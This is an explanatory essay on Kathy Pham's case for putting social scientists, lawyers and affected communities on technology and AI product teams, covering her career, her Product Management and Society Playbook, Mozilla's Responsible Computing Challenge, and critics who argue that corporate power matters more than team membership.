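# Kathy Pham's argument for interdisciplinary teams in building technology and AI

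## Who Kathy Pham is and what she argues

Kathy Pham is a computer scientist and product leader who argues that engineers should not decide alone what technology companies build. She wants social scientists, lawyers, historians, ethicists and the people a product affects to take part from the start. In the wider debate about why software and AI systems cause unintended harm, Pham attributes much of the harm to programmers knowing too little about the society that uses their code. Critics put more weight on who has the power to overrule whom inside a company. Hiring can fill a gap in knowledge, but a company that ignores what its staff already know needs another remedy.

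Pham has worked in both the technology industry and government. In her *Harvard Commencement Speech 2019, Technology and Responsibility* (2019), she told graduates that she had led a small team at Google Health, planned storage capacity for Google Search and worked on hospital data at IBM. In 2014 she joined the United States Digital Service, a White House unit that brings technologists into government. The Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's centre for research on the internet and society, lists two later government posts: deputy chief technology officer of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, and from 2023 first executive director of the National AI Advisory Committee. She has also worked at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and as vice president of AI at Workday, which sells payroll and personnel software. At Harvard she teaches Product Management and Society. The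 healthcare company ReviveHealth (2026) announced her appointment as head of AI on May 28, 2026. The Berkman Klein Center lists that post as current, but the Harvard Kennedy School describes it, like her Workday job, in the past tense. A speaker biography for an October 7 conference, Mind the Product's *Kathy Pham*, also lists it as current, so she may well still hold it.

A "sociotechnical" approach considers a technology together with the people, institutions and rules around it, because each shapes the other. A sociotechnical study of a program that scores mortgage applications would examine the loan officers who rely on it and the past lending that supplied its data, as well as the code. The word is common in AI research. Tamkin (2024), in *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*, uses it for the questions that the Societal Impacts team at the AI company Anthropic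 works on, such as discrimination in language models' decisions. Pham shares the idea, though the word appears in neither her 2019 speech nor her 2024 opinion piece. She led the development of the Shorenstein Center's *Product Management and Society Playbook*, which is based on the premise that technology and society shape each other.

"Tech ethics" means the efforts, widespread since about 2016, to bring ethics into the teaching, design, use and governance of digital technology. Pham has been close to the centre of these efforts. In 2017 she and the anthropologist Mary Gray founded the Ethical Tech Working Group at the Berkman Klein Center. But she does not regard the ethical questions as new, and she opened her talk at a conference of product managers by saying so, according to Mind the Product's *Product society and ethics by Kathy Pham* (2019).

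### The argument step by step

Pham begins with how technology companies classify their staff. In an essay for the business magazine Fast Company, *Want to fix big tech?* (2019), she describes workplaces where people ask each other "Are you Eng or Non-Eng?", meaning an engineer or anything else. The division appears in hiring databases, everyday talk and the way leaders identify their employees. She argues that it also ranks people, because engineers' opinions overshadow those of designers and anyone trained in the humanities. Her evidence is her own experience at several large employers, which is good evidence that this sorting happens but weaker evidence of how much it affects outcomes.

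When engineers' opinions decide what a company builds, the product will reflect the gaps in their knowledge. These gaps matter because engineers now write the programs that select people's news, judge their mortgage applications and price their insurance. In the commencement speech, Pham said that the developers of newsfeed and search-ranking algorithms, herself included, had not fully foreseen how bad actors could hijack them, and that a better grasp of the humanities might have helped. She partly blamed the end of Google Health on a poor understanding of what patients and caretakers needed. A more serious case is Myanmar, where users posted anti-Muslim hatred on Facebook before and after state-led violence displaced 700,000 Rohingya in 2017. In Georgia Tech's *Ethics in Tech*, Pham attributes the problem to the company not knowing that Facebook was the main source of news for many people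 there.

In each of these cases a product went wrong and its makers lacked some relevant knowledge, but it is harder to show that the missing knowledge caused the failure. Pham herself gave another cause in the commencement speech. She said that companies often care more about growth and engagement than about effects on users, and that speed and scale are valued most. A sociologist on the team could supply the missing knowledge without changing what the company rewards.

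In *At tech companies, let's share the reins*, an opinion piece from February 2024, Pham wrote that engineers had often overlooked problems such as racist outputs and toxic training data, and that cognitive scientists and media theorists had confronted them only afterwards. She called this order backward. Her clearest explanation of why the early stages matter is a comparison with car making, which she gave to Freund in *Kathy Pham, CS 07, MS CS 09*, a profile for Georgia Tech alumni. Every small decision pushes the car in a certain direction, so the builders cannot wait until it is finished to look for problems. Software is easier to change than a car, and many companies revise their products every week, so the comparison works best for choices that later work depends on, such as which data to collect and which categories to record.

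The gender field in a database is a choice of this kind. An engineer who stores gender as a Boolean, a variable that can hold only two values, has decided, perhaps without noticing, that the system cannot record anyone who fits neither value. Every form, report and model that uses the field then has the same limit. Pham imagines the engineer asking a lawyer or social scientist whether two choices are enough. She thinks a simple conversation like this can prevent bias and make a later audit unnecessary. It could plausibly prevent bias, but the claim about audits goes too far, since auditors also look for problems nobody thought to raise, and the conversation only happens if the engineer already suspects there is something to ask.

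Her other example in the piece is trucking, her late father's job. She asks how many of the engineers working to streamline the industry spend time talking with truckers. The people who do the job have the knowledge these engineers need, so hiring an ethicist would not fill this gap.

### Four claims inside the argument

The problems in the gender field and trucker examples need different remedies. Pham's argument contains four claims, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

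Pham argues that engineers should learn social science. When Mozilla launched its Responsible Computing Challenge, which funds ethics teaching within computer science degrees, Packt Hub quoted her as saying that students must learn what software should and should not do, as well as what it can do. She told Freund that computer scientists are in many ways social scientists, whether they want to be or not. The training need not turn every programmer into a sociologist, because a key part of it, as she describes it, is learning to recognise which people to talk to. That partly addresses the difficulty with the gender field, where the engineer has to know enough to ask.

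Pham also claims that experts from other fields should be on the team. She told Freund that computer scientists will not find the answers just by thinking harder, because they lack the training, and she named the social sciences, political philosophy, law and history as fields to draw on. As an example, she said that engineers building tools for remote learning in 2020 did not always know which students had internet access at home. Teaching engineers more about other fields would not by itself bring other experts onto the team, and a company might even treat that wider education as a reason not to hire them. Currier (2018), in *Ethics in Computing Panel*, transcribed Pham's remark that graduates who combine computer science with philosophy or social science have the hardest time finding jobs, and that employers should rethink what makes a good engineer. She was repeating what she kept hearing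 in universities, and gave no figures.

A person can have a seat on the team without having standing, which means a recognised say that can change or stop a decision. The abstract of a talk Pham gave to software developers in 2018, QCon New York's *Ethics in Computing, From Academia to Industry*, describes engineers who work in silos and occasionally pull in other disciplines as "thought partners". Those partners can comment but do little more. In the commencement speech, Pham wanted the other disciplines "paired equally" with engineering. The group that grew out of her working group refers to "respect for all disciplines as equals" in its statement, which appears in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Ethical Tech Collective* (2022). But a team can respect its anthropologist and still release the product over the anthropologist's objection. Pham comes closer to asking for authority in All Tech Is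 Human's *Kathy Pham profile interview*, where she says that experts in responsible technology should be part of product decisions. She does not say there or in the 2024 opinion piece who prevails when those experts and the engineers disagree. This is a gap in her argument, because her diagnosis starts from a hierarchy of opinions, and disagreements are where such a hierarchy shows.

Finally, Pham counts affected communities as experts, including people who never use a product but are touched by it. Her 2018 speaker biography, QCon New York's *Kathy Pham*, already lists "user and community voices in product development" among her working group's topics, and the group's later statement places lived experience alongside industry training and academic study. Her own wording varies in strength. In the commencement speech she told developers to observe communities and understand how they use products,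 which treats communities as subjects of study. The trucker example asks engineers to talk with people. Treating truckers fully as experts would also mean giving them standing, which few companies would find as easy as arranging a conversation.

All four claims depend on Pham's premise, stated in her 2019 conference talk, that power lies with the builders. According to Mind the Product, she accepted that companies always have hierarchies but said the real power lies in a product team's ability to ask about social consequences. The team can do this in its daily meetings or during an A/B test, when it tries two versions of a feature on different groups of users and can check whether one group fares worse. If she is right, changing who builds a product will change the product, but it will achieve much less if executives or investors make the decisions that matter.

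### How the emphasis has moved since 2018

Pham has stressed different claims at different times without withdrawing any of them. In 2018 she emphasized respect across disciplines. That April, her working group held the Berkman Klein Center's *Honoring All Expertise*, where computer scientists, historians, lawyers, ethnographers, designers, philosophers and scholars of race and gender gave short talks on how to build more publicly accountable technologies. Her QCon talk addressed both universities and employers. She argued that students learn to write efficient code that works at large scale, and that performance reviews at work then reflect the same priorities.

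The 2019 Fast Company essay focused on universities. Its full title calls for a change in the classes required for a computer science degree, and the Berkman Klein Center's *Want to fix big tech?* quotes her hope of "recasting computer science and social science as compatible". The remedy does not fully match the problem. The essay opens with how companies rank their staff, and graduates with a broader education would still work under that ranking. Two days after the essay came out, Pham gave the commencement speech, which uses some of the same examples but says more about involving other disciplines.

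In 2024 Pham stood by the essay but wrote that teaching reform was too slow to be enough on its own, and that companies had to break down the divide between engineers and everyone else themselves, immediately. The length of a degree supports her argument, since a student who started a reformed four-year course in autumn 2019 would have graduated in 2023 as a junior engineer with little influence. Pham saw some progress in companies' trust and safety teams, which deal with abuse and harmful content, but thought they were still siloed. She considered Airbnb, Salesforce and Workday, her employer at the time, better models.

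Pham gave her interview to All Tech Is Human, an organisation that connects engineers with people from the social sciences and humanities, while she was at Workday. In it she says the biggest barrier she has seen is the "language gap between disciplines", by which she means their differing priorities, assumptions and shared knowledge. Specialists in responsible technology may not put their concepts in a form that engineers can implement, and engineers struggle to explain their own constraints. In 2019 she mainly blamed a culture that ranked engineers first, but in the interview she attributes the problem to both sides.

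The change may reflect experience, since a company can only notice a translation problem once it employs both experts and engineers. It also affects which solution would work. If the problem is translation, giving the experts more authority could leave them issuing instructions that nobody can implement. But if the experts lack rank, managers will still overrule their advice even when engineers understand it. A company can have both problems, and Pham does not say how to tell which one is causing the harm.

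Her current work has moved further from the makeup of teams. She founded a lab called Agents of Purpose to study human agency, people's capacity to make their own choices and act on them. According to the Harvard Kennedy School, the lab uses a framework called CAP (capability, agency and purpose) to consider what AI can do, what people should still choose to do themselves, and why. Pham told All Tech Is Human that AI increasingly shapes decisions it once only supported, and sometimes takes them away. People may welcome that when they need help but resent it when they find meaning in the task. She wants AI systems to amplify people's intentions instead of overriding them. She had a similar concern in 2018, when she co-founded a project called ai-in-the-loop. The name reverses "human-in-the-loop", the usual term for designs in which a person supervises or assists an automated system. The project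 explored how AI could fit into people's lives rather than how people could fit around AI.

In Workday's *Unleashing Humanity's Edge in the Age of AI*, a recorded conversation with the MIT researcher Kate Darling, Pham said that dividing work between people and machines requires understanding what the work actually looks like. To learn which parts of the job truckers would rather keep, a team has to ask them, much as she argued in 2024.

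### Purpose first, and the case of long context windows

In the 2024 opinion piece, Pham argued that a shortage of people from the humanities leads to missed opportunities as well as harm, because companies build AI systems first and look for a use later. Her example, now dated, was the context window, the amount of text a language model can take in at once. OpenAI then offered a window of 128,000 tokens and Anthropic one of 200,000. A token is a fragment of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word, so these windows held very roughly 96,000 and 150,000 words, the length of a book or two. Pham called them technically impressive but said they had no clear objectives until someone put them to a meaningful use.

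In 2026, people use long context windows for ordinary work. Programmers rely on AI agents that carry out software tasks in many steps. Such an agent needs room for the source files, its instructions, the test results and a record of what it has already tried, and with a short window it would lose the early steps partway through the job. People also load long contracts, reports and case files and ask the model about them. In her conversation with Darling, Pham praised language models for processing large amounts of information, and remarked that a machine can read 80 books overnight and she cannot. She was talking about bulk reading in general, since 80 books would not fit into a 200,000-token window at once, but a long window makes such reading easier because the model can take in each book whole.

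Pham allowed that research without a clear goal is not necessarily a bad thing. She objected that training these systems takes a great deal of money and energy while known needs go unmet, such as better cancer detection for people with darker skin. The later success of long windows does not answer that objection, since a capability can turn out useful and still not have been the best use of the money. But it weakens the case for treating the lack of a stated purpose as a sign that the wrong people were involved, because people often find uses for general capabilities after they exist.

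The advice to start from a purpose works better for products, where somebody has to choose a user and a problem. Pham's example is Kiazi Bora, an app in Tanzania. Its creators identified a lack of agricultural literacy among women in East Africa, then built a chatbot to help. Starting from the problem determines whom the chatbot is for and what it must be able to explain.

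## How Pham would organise the work

Pham has turned the advice to start from a problem into a procedure, the *Product Management and Society Playbook*. She wrote it with Devyn Greenberg, Sahil Joshi, Medha Patki and Nagela Nukuna, all former students or teaching assistants on her Harvard course. Product and Society, the Harvard initiative behind the course, first planned to release it in autumn 2021, and the beta version dates from May 2024. Its nine main sections follow the product lifecycle, from defining the problem to maintenance. Its main readers are product managers, who decide with a team what to build, for whom and in what order.

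Much of Pham's advice is ordinary good practice in software, such as talking to users and building in short cycles. The less usual part, as the Shorenstein Center describes it, is attention to people who never use a product but are affected by it.

### The stages, worked through one case

Pham's 2020 example of remote-learning software shows why those people matter, since some pupils have no internet access at home. Her own class moved online easily, and in the Berkman Klein Center's *Early reflections on transitioning to online teaching* (2020), she credited Harvard's technology staff with having Zoom and other equipment ready. A team that talked only to people in her position would have concluded that video lessons work.

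Suppose a company is building such software for a school district. For the first stage, Pham and her co-authors advise, "Own the problem, not the product," in the highlights on the Shorenstein Center Playbook's website. A company that already sells video calls will tend to define the problem as moving lessons onto video. If it owns the problem, its task is to keep every pupil learning while the buildings are shut, and video is only one way to do that. Teachers, district officials and parents should take part at this stage, along with somebody who has studied unequal access to the internet, because they can still change what the project is.

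The team then maps its stakeholders. Pupils without a connection are non-users, so the software's records will not include them. To find them, the team needs the district's enrolment list and teachers who know which pupils have stopped responding. Pham and her co-authors suggest a RACI chart, which lists who is responsible for the work, accountable for the result, consulted or informed. A parents' group listed as "consulted" can only give an opinion, while a district official listed as "accountable" can refuse to approve the product.

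The next step is a discovery sprint, a short period of research into the problem and the people concerned before anyone builds anything. Pham and her co-authors tell teams never to skip it. The researchers would telephone families or send paper forms home, since an online survey would miss the pupils they most need to hear from. They might find three children sharing a parent's phone with a monthly data limit. Families and teachers can change a lot at this stage. Their answers could lead the team to replace live video with lessons that pupils download at a library, or to conclude that the district should spend its money on internet connections instead of software. A company that sells software will find the second conclusion hard to accept. But the Playbook adopts a definition of public interest technology (work to see that technology serves the public good) under which technologists sometimes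 question whether a product should exist at all.

During design and building, engineers and designers work in short cycles, and families and teachers can test each version on old phones and slow connections. Features and wording can change as a result. Pham and her co-authors make wording a separate stage and stress what users read when something goes wrong. If the connection drops, for example, a pupil needs to know whether the work is saved and how else to hand it in.

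Other choices are hard to change by then. To work offline, the software has to keep lessons and answers on the device and reconcile them with the central records later, which affects almost every part of the program. Adding this to software built for a constant connection could mean rewriting much of it. In the Product Thinking Podcast episode *Building Responsible Products with Kathy Pham* (2021), Pham said that "the moment something is built it's really hard to reverse".

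The team also has to decide what counts as success. The Playbook warns against "vanity metrics" such as clicks and numbers of users. Imagine that the district has 1,000 pupils, 800 of them have a reliable connection and an account, and 760 log in every day. The company can truthfully report that 95% of its users are active, even though 240 pupils, almost a quarter of the district, don't log in every day. A better measure is the share of all enrolled pupils who finish the week's work, with separate figures for those with and without internet at home. Teachers and district officials should help choose the measure, because the engineers will use it to decide which problems to work on next.

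Pham and her co-authors admit that maintenance is less glamorous than release, but they want a team ready for when the system fails or does not meet people's needs. Families change phones and run out of data, so teachers and support staff need a way to report problems, and engineers need paid time to fix them. At this stage, people outside the company can get faults repaired but will struggle to change the basic design.

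### Who can stop a decision

The Playbook helps a team decide whom to involve, but when people disagree, their standing depends on their position in the company. The table compares how four common arrangements usually work, though any company could write stronger rules.

| Arrangement | When its people see the product | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Champion inside the product team | From the first meeting | Whatever they can persuade the team or its manager to stop |
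| Central ethics office | Often late, at a review before release | A release, if company rules require the office's approval |
| Outside advisory board | When executives ask for advice | Nothing, unless its charter binds the company |
| Community members on the team | From the first meeting, if they join by then | Little, unless their role includes a right to approve or refuse |

Pham recommends that product teams have a responsible technology champion, a team member whose job is to raise social and ethical questions. She told All Tech Is Human that the role is modelled on the security champion, typically a developer who watches for security flaws in the team's own work and keeps in touch with the company's security specialists. She also recommends including members of affected communities on teams, as the Playbook does.

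Pham prefers embedding people to setting up a separate team mainly because the language gap between disciplines makes it hard to turn a concern into a change in the product. There is also a practical reason, which is that a product team can make design changes that moderators cannot. In his talk *Governing the Social Media City*, Sahar Massachi (2021), who had worked on election integrity at Facebook, argued that companies rely too much on moderators, who judge one post at a time under increasingly complicated rules. He preferred design changes, such as temporarily locking people out of posting to groups if they post in many at once, or making new accounts wait before they can use features that spammers abuse.

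People who work in trust and safety describe the same separation. In an event notice titled *Product's Relationship with Trust & Safety*, the Integrity Institute, a professional group for the field, complains that companies see this work as separate from product development or even opposed to it. It adds that trust and safety features often fix problems caused by how the company built the product.

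Embedding has a drawback, however. The Trust & Safety Professional Association warns in *Approaches to Trust & Safety* that staff who report to the head of a business unit have an incentive to go along with decisions that serve only growth and profit. According to the association, most large technology companies have centralised trust and safety work. Its warning is a professional judgement, not a measured effect, but it applies directly to a champion whose manager also has a release date to meet.

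The comparison with security suggests a way round this. A security champion can usually call on a central team, and many companies will not release software with a serious known flaw. A responsible technology champion without a similar office or rule to appeal to can only persuade. The champion and a central office therefore work better together than either does alone, because the champion can notice problems early and the office can hold up a release. Pham does not go that far in her interview, but she is aware of the difficulty. Responding to Massachi in 2021, she asked how companies empower integrity staff to do their jobs, and noted that some people who worked on integrity and ethics had been fired.

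### Universities and the Responsible Computing Challenge

Pham wants universities to embed ethics in technical courses, much as she wants companies to embed champions in product teams. The Responsible Computing Challenge, which she founded at Mozilla, funds this work. Mozilla's *Announcing a Competition for Ethics in Computer Science* (2018) offered up to $3.5 million from Mozilla and three philanthropic funders. Winners could receive up to $150,000 to develop and test an idea, and a later round offered up to $200,000 to spread the best ones. Pham wanted ethics to be as much a part of the degree as algorithms or networking.

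Thirty-five industry leaders backed the launch in an open letter, Mozilla Foundation's *Putting Humanity at the Heart of Technical Education*. The signatories, who included Microsoft's chief technology officer and a co-founder of Airbnb, wrote that ethics should not be optional for computing students. They made no promise about whom their companies would hire or promote, which left universities to make the changes.

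Mozilla's *$2.4 Million in Prizes for Schools Teaching Ethics Alongside Computer Science* (2019) announced the first 17 awards, which funded different kinds of changes to courses. At the University of Utah, students learning the algorithms behind bitcoin mining would also study its energy use. Harvard paired computer scientists with doctoral students in philosophy, who helped write ethics modules for technical courses. At the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, "red teams" would search students' projects for possible harm to society, and Miami Dade College planned projects with local nonprofits and government agencies. The Utah course broadens what an engineer knows, while Harvard's also shows students two disciplines working together. Only projects like Miami Dade's bring in people from outside the university.

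Pham also co-edited *Teaching Responsible Computing*, a playbook of lessons for other teachers, according to Civic Science Fellows' *Kathy Pham is co-editor of Mozilla's Teaching Responsible Computing playbook* (2021). The grant winners had agreed to publish their materials openly, so a college without a grant could adapt a module that another college had already tried.

In 2022 Mozilla took the programme to Kenya and India with money from USAID, the US foreign aid agency. Eight Kenyan universities joined in 2023. The nine Indian universities received $25,000 each, according to Mozilla Foundation's *The Responsible Computing Challenge Announces First Awardees in India* (2024). At the University of Embu in Kenya, humanities faculty led a team of computing, business and education students who worked with small-scale farmers on a model that predicts maize disease. This is close to what Pham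 wants from companies, where engineers would work with people from other fields without being in charge.

Mozilla dropped "Science" from the programme's original name, the Responsible Computer Science Challenge, in 2023 to bring in more of the humanities, law and design. That October it gave $2.225 million to 15 American curricula, an average of about $148,000 each. *Mozilla Announces 15 New Responsible Computing Challenge Awardees in the US* (Mozilla Foundation, 2023) lists Stillman College in Alabama, which planned a course on technology in the public interest for social science and humanities faculty at nine historically Black colleges, and the University of Michigan, which proposed teaching computing students about disability cultures.

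The programme is still running, with other people in charge. Mozilla lists eight South African universities that joined in 2025 and nine American ones that joined in 2026, and names the Mellon Foundation as the programme's current outside funder. The grant terms are now closer to Pham's full argument. Mozilla Foundation's *Responsible Computing Challenge funding opportunity*, the call for the 2026 grants of up to $125,000, excluded proposals for a standalone ethics course and required applicants to involve local community organisations.

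Mozilla counts 64,211 students and 882 faculty and staff across the four countries, so the courses spread well beyond the first winners. But these are user counts, the kind of measure that Pham and her Playbook co-authors distrust, and they cannot show whether the teaching changed what students later did.

### Technologists among lawyers and officials

In government, the roles in Pham's argument are reversed. Lawyers, policy officials and contracting staff usually make the decisions, and engineers are the outsiders whose knowledge is missing. The White House created the US Digital Service in August 2014, after the health insurance website HealthCare.gov failed at its launch the previous autumn. Pham, who left the unit in March 2018, said in her US Digital Service profile that it let her combine her technical background and her "passion for service".

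The work also shaped her later advice. Pham and her co-authors name the Digital Service's *Digital Services Playbook*, which begins with understanding what people need, as an inspiration for their own playbook. Her course at the Harvard Kennedy School admits students with no software experience, so future officials can learn to lead teams that include engineers.

Pham helped build the Federal Trade Commission's first Office of Technology, whose technologists support the commission's lawyers in investigations. A lawyer can read an app's privacy policy, but checking whether the app sends data to companies the policy doesn't mention takes technical skill. The technologists' findings can strengthen a case, though the commissioners vote on whether to bring it. The office is centralised, an arrangement Pham finds less promising in companies. It may suit a regulator better because the commission's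 lawyers want to find the problem and have no product to release.

The National AI Advisory Committee, which Pham also served, has less authority. It brings together people from companies, universities and civil society to advise the president, who can ignore their recommendations.

Even the Digital Service, whose engineers worked directly on government systems, depended on the president's support. In January 2025 President Trump renamed it the US DOGE Service and made it part of his cost-cutting drive. Technologists still worked among government officials, but their purpose had changed.

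## The critics' case: power matters more than team membership

Some of the sharpest criticism of tech ethics came from Pham's own Ethical Tech Working Group, which met weekly at Harvard from 2017 to 2020. People often stopped one another to ask what a word meant, because it meant something different in their own field. In 2021, regular members published a dozen articles in *Technology Ethics in Action*, a special issue of the Journal of Social Computing.

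Pham signed the editorial with the issue's editor, Ben Green, then a researcher at the University of Michigan. They wanted reformers to look beyond design to the governance of technology, since many of the central problems come from wider social and political injustices. They also said the contributors disagreed about what role ethics should play. Signing the editorial didn't commit Pham to every article, but it shows that she did not think better teams would be enough on their own.

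Few critics address Pham by name. Green, who thanks her for comments on his article, criticizes the movement as a whole, including its codes, ethics boards, courses and toolkits. Some of the movement's critics reject things Pham doesn't propose, while others contradict her directly.

### Principles, engineers and incentives

In *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, Green (2021) argues that the many ethical principles companies and governments have written are too vague to guide anyone. He cites a 2019 survey that found 84 sets of AI guidelines, none of them from Africa or South America. The guidelines mostly agree on values such as fairness and transparency, but people disagree about how to apply them. A bank and a rejected applicant can both believe in fair lending and still disagree about the decision. The principles are also hard to enforce. According to Green, company ethics boards can't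 veto projects, and professional societies have little power to punish members who break their codes.

The complaint about vagueness hardly applies to Pham's argument, because she relies more on people and working methods than on written principles. A social scientist on the team can explain what fairness would require for a particular loan product. But the complaint about enforcement applies, since she doesn't say who prevails in a disagreement.

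Green's next objection contradicts the premise of Pham's 2019 keynote, that power lies with the builders. According to Mind the Product's summary, she wanted change to start from the bottom up, with product teams calling in experts when the answers to their questions looked worrying. Green replies that individual engineers usually have little power to change a company's strategy. Executives can keep them from seeing the full scope of a project, and those who protest often resign or lose their positions while the project continues. He blames the harm on business models that depend on mass data collection, on monopoly power and on the exploitation of workers and natural resources. He also blames the exclusion of women, minorities and non-technical experts from design and governance. Pham makes this last complaint too, so the two differ mainly in how much they expect including these groups to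 achieve.

Both claims hold for some decisions. A product team chooses how to store gender in a database, and executives may never hear about it. But the team doesn't choose whether the company makes its money from advertising or bids for military work. Even Pham's example in the keynote depends on a decision made above the team. In 2016 Airbnb responded to racism on its platform by creating a permanent product team to fight bias. The team could change the product, but the company had to decide to fund the team and keep it.

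Engineers have more power when they act together. Green credits the most notable improvements in technology to collective action by workers, activists, journalists and scholars. Google, for instance, withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, after its employees raised ethical concerns. In 2019, 2,556 Google workers signed a petition against a member of the company's new AI ethics council who had campaigned against LGBT rights, and Google abandoned the council about a week after announcing it. These cases support a version of Pham's claim, but the workers succeeded by organising. Asking good questions in a daily meeting would probably not have been enough. The gains also may not last. According to Green, Google was aggressively pursuing new defence contracts several years after leaving Maven.

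His last argument is that companies resist ethics when it conflicts with revenue, and prefer reforms that cost little and look good. Microsoft published AI principles that included privacy, then invested in AnyVision, an Israeli facial recognition company whose technology supported military surveillance of Palestinians in the West Bank. A more varied team would face the same pressure to protect revenue. Pham criticised the pursuit of growth in her commencement speech, but her proposals for teams would not change how companies make money.

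### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

Green's main example is Google's treatment of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-led its Ethical AI team. In 2020 they and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, which were central to Google's business. Managers asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees, saying that it ignored recent work on reducing those risks. Gebru set conditions for staying, and in December Google ended her employment immediately. Google says she resigned, but Gebru says it fired her.

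Mitchell publicly criticised Google and used automated software to search emails for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by removing confidential documents and other employees' private data (Kahn, 2021, *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*).

Green uses the case to show how a company can advertise its concern for ethics while suppressing ethical criticism of its own products. He adds that Google had widened its review of papers on "sensitive topics" and told researchers to strike a positive tone. Gebru's departure supports his argument better than Mitchell's does, because the reason Google gave for firing Mitchell did not involve the paper.

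The case is awkward for Pham because Gebru is a computer scientist with a Stanford doctorate, so a culture that ranks engineers above everyone else can't explain why managers overruled her. She had expertise and a senior position, but not enough power to prevail. However, she worked in research and the dispute was about a publication, so it doesn't show what would happen to an anthropologist who objected to a feature during a product meeting. That objection would be less public and perhaps easier to accept.

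About 2,700 Google employees signed a letter condemning Gebru's treatment. The company later promised to change how it reviewed papers on sensitive subjects, but neither she nor Mitchell got her job back.

### Ethics-washing and the reply to it

Green suspects that the companies benefit from these failures. "Ethics-washing" means using the language of ethics to deflect criticism or regulation without changing conduct. Green cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who served on the European Commission's expert group on AI. Four of its 52 members were ethicists. Metzinger was assigned to draft "red lines" that AI applications should not cross, but industry representatives had them removed.

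Pham could fairly answer that four ethicists among 52 members is poor representation, but eight would still have been outvoted. The ethicists needed a majority or the right to block a text they thought empty, and they were given neither.

The lawyer Elettra Bietti accepts much of this criticism but thinks it has gone too far. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2021), she uses "ethics bashing" to mean dismissing moral philosophy because companies misuse the word "ethics". She points out that anyone who calls a company's conduct unjust is already making a moral argument, and that philosophy helps people make it well. For example, someone who objects to surveillance because it causes discrimination may be satisfied with safeguards, while someone who thinks it denies people respect may want to ban it. Unless they work through their reasons, they could campaign together without realizing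 that they want different laws.

Bietti's middle way supports Pham's belief that other disciplines have something to contribute, but gives less support to employing their experts inside companies. Bietti writes that an ethics board's power to constrain the company's pursuit of profit matters, as well as the diversity of its members' backgrounds, and she doubts that boards usually have that power. She attributes IBM's decision in June 2020 to stop offering general-purpose facial recognition to political pressure after the police killing of George Floyd, not to the company's internal ethics work. She therefore wants most ethics work done outside companies and funded mainly by other sources. Pham's embedded experts would see the product much earlier than Bietti's outsiders, but the outsiders could criticise it without risking their jobs.

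Many critics would rather have regulation than ethics. Gebru, who now runs an independent research institute and won a Right Livelihood Award in 2026, is one of the best known. In Democracy Now!'s interview *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, published in October 2026, she accused AI leaders of lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" to escape liability under existing laws. If she is right, a company could use even sincere ethicists as evidence that it needs no outside supervision.

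In *The Promise and Limits of Lawfulness* (2021), the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen warns that companies fight over law too. Amazon, she writes, increased its political donations in Virginia tenfold over four years before lawmakers passed a privacy bill that Amazon had drafted. Her other example is Uber, which faced several scandals in 2017, including allegations of sexual harassment. Its board hired a former US attorney general to investigate the workplace, then replaced the chief executive and reformed the company's governance. Uber could then present itself as law-abiding, while the pricing methods that squeezed its drivers stayed in place because they were legal.

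Viljoen still expects law to play a key part in reform. A statute can bind a company, unlike an employee's advice. But regulation doesn't solve the problem of power, since a company powerful enough to ignore its ethicists may also be able to write the rules.

### Whether other disciplines would help

Other critics question the proposed solution more than the account of the problem. Randy Connolly's *Why Computing Belongs Within the Social Sciences* argues that ethics teaching won't solve computing's social problems. A single compulsory ethics course among courses on algorithms and programming suggests to students that the subject is marginal. Connolly would replace some computing courses with social science and hire sociologists, psychologists and anthropologists into computing departments. He notes that anthropology students have learned for almost 50 years that observers' culture biases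 what they see, yet AI researchers were surprised to find human bias in their training data.

Pham agrees with most of this, as her 2019 essay and the Responsible Computing Challenge show. Connolly's objection applies mainly to projects that bring in only philosophers, because he thinks studying how people and institutions behave would help more than philosophy. But his proposal is open to Green's criticism, because a graduate who has studied power in a sociology class will recognise it in the workplace but still be subject to a manager's authority.

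In their Wired opinion piece *To Really 'Disrupt,' Tech Needs to Listen to Actual Researchers*, Irani and Chowdhury (2019) share Pham's complaint that Silicon Valley values technical knowledge above social knowledge. Like her, they count people without academic credentials as experts, naming nurses, Uber drivers and welfare recipients. But they add that successful technology "requires more than socially-wise engineers". They point to tech workers who had used petitions, work slowdowns and walkouts to protest unethical projects, and they want citizens and community groups to be able to act collectively too. Pham's published advice covers conversations within a team in much more detail than what team members should do when those conversations fail.

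Knowledge can still change which questions people ask. Blakeley Payne, who studied AI ethics education at MIT, gives an example in an essay for the Tang Institute, a teaching centre at an American school. A 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Gebru found that commercial facial analysis programs classified gender much less accurately for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Payne had trained in mathematics and computer science, and her first thought was to add more varied faces to the data. African American studies and critical race studies led her to ask whether a more accurate system would make it easier for the police to watch Black communities. Pham hopes for this kind of help. Bietti uses a similar example and doubts that a philosopher employed by the company could pursue the question, because the company may allow corrections to the algorithm but not a discussion of whether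 to sell it.

Other disciplines have also done harm, so adding them to a team doesn't guarantee better results. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, Canadian social workers took thousands of Indigenous children from their families and placed most of them in non-Indigenous homes. These social workers had both training in human welfare and authority. Philosophy is open to misuse too. Bietti mentions MIT's Moral Machine, an online experiment that made a game of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whom to save. The experiment was meant to produce guidelines for self-driving cars, and its critics said that this misused a method meant for reasoning about particular cases.

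Green's account of genetics is a harder case for Pham because it concerns timing. In the 1990s and 2000s, researchers on some projects on human genetic variation tried to address ethics from the earliest stages of research design. Green says they still treated ethics as an addition to the science and avoided responsibility for how their work shaped ideas about human difference. Early involvement therefore isn't enough, although late involvement would hardly have worked better.

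Pham's best answer is that she doesn't want to hand decisions to any one profession and counts lived experience as expertise. An Indigenous parent on a child welfare project would have known things that the social workers did not. The parent would also have needed the authority to stop a child's removal. So the professions' bad record strengthens the case for giving affected communities standing and relying less on credentials.

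### When communities take part

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* that involving communities can also become "participation-washing", in which a company gains legitimacy by inviting people in without giving them influence. They use "participation as work" for the labour that people contribute to machine learning, often without pay or even knowing about it. For example, people label images when they identify traffic lights to prove they are human, and drivers who use Google Maps supply the data for its traffic predictions.

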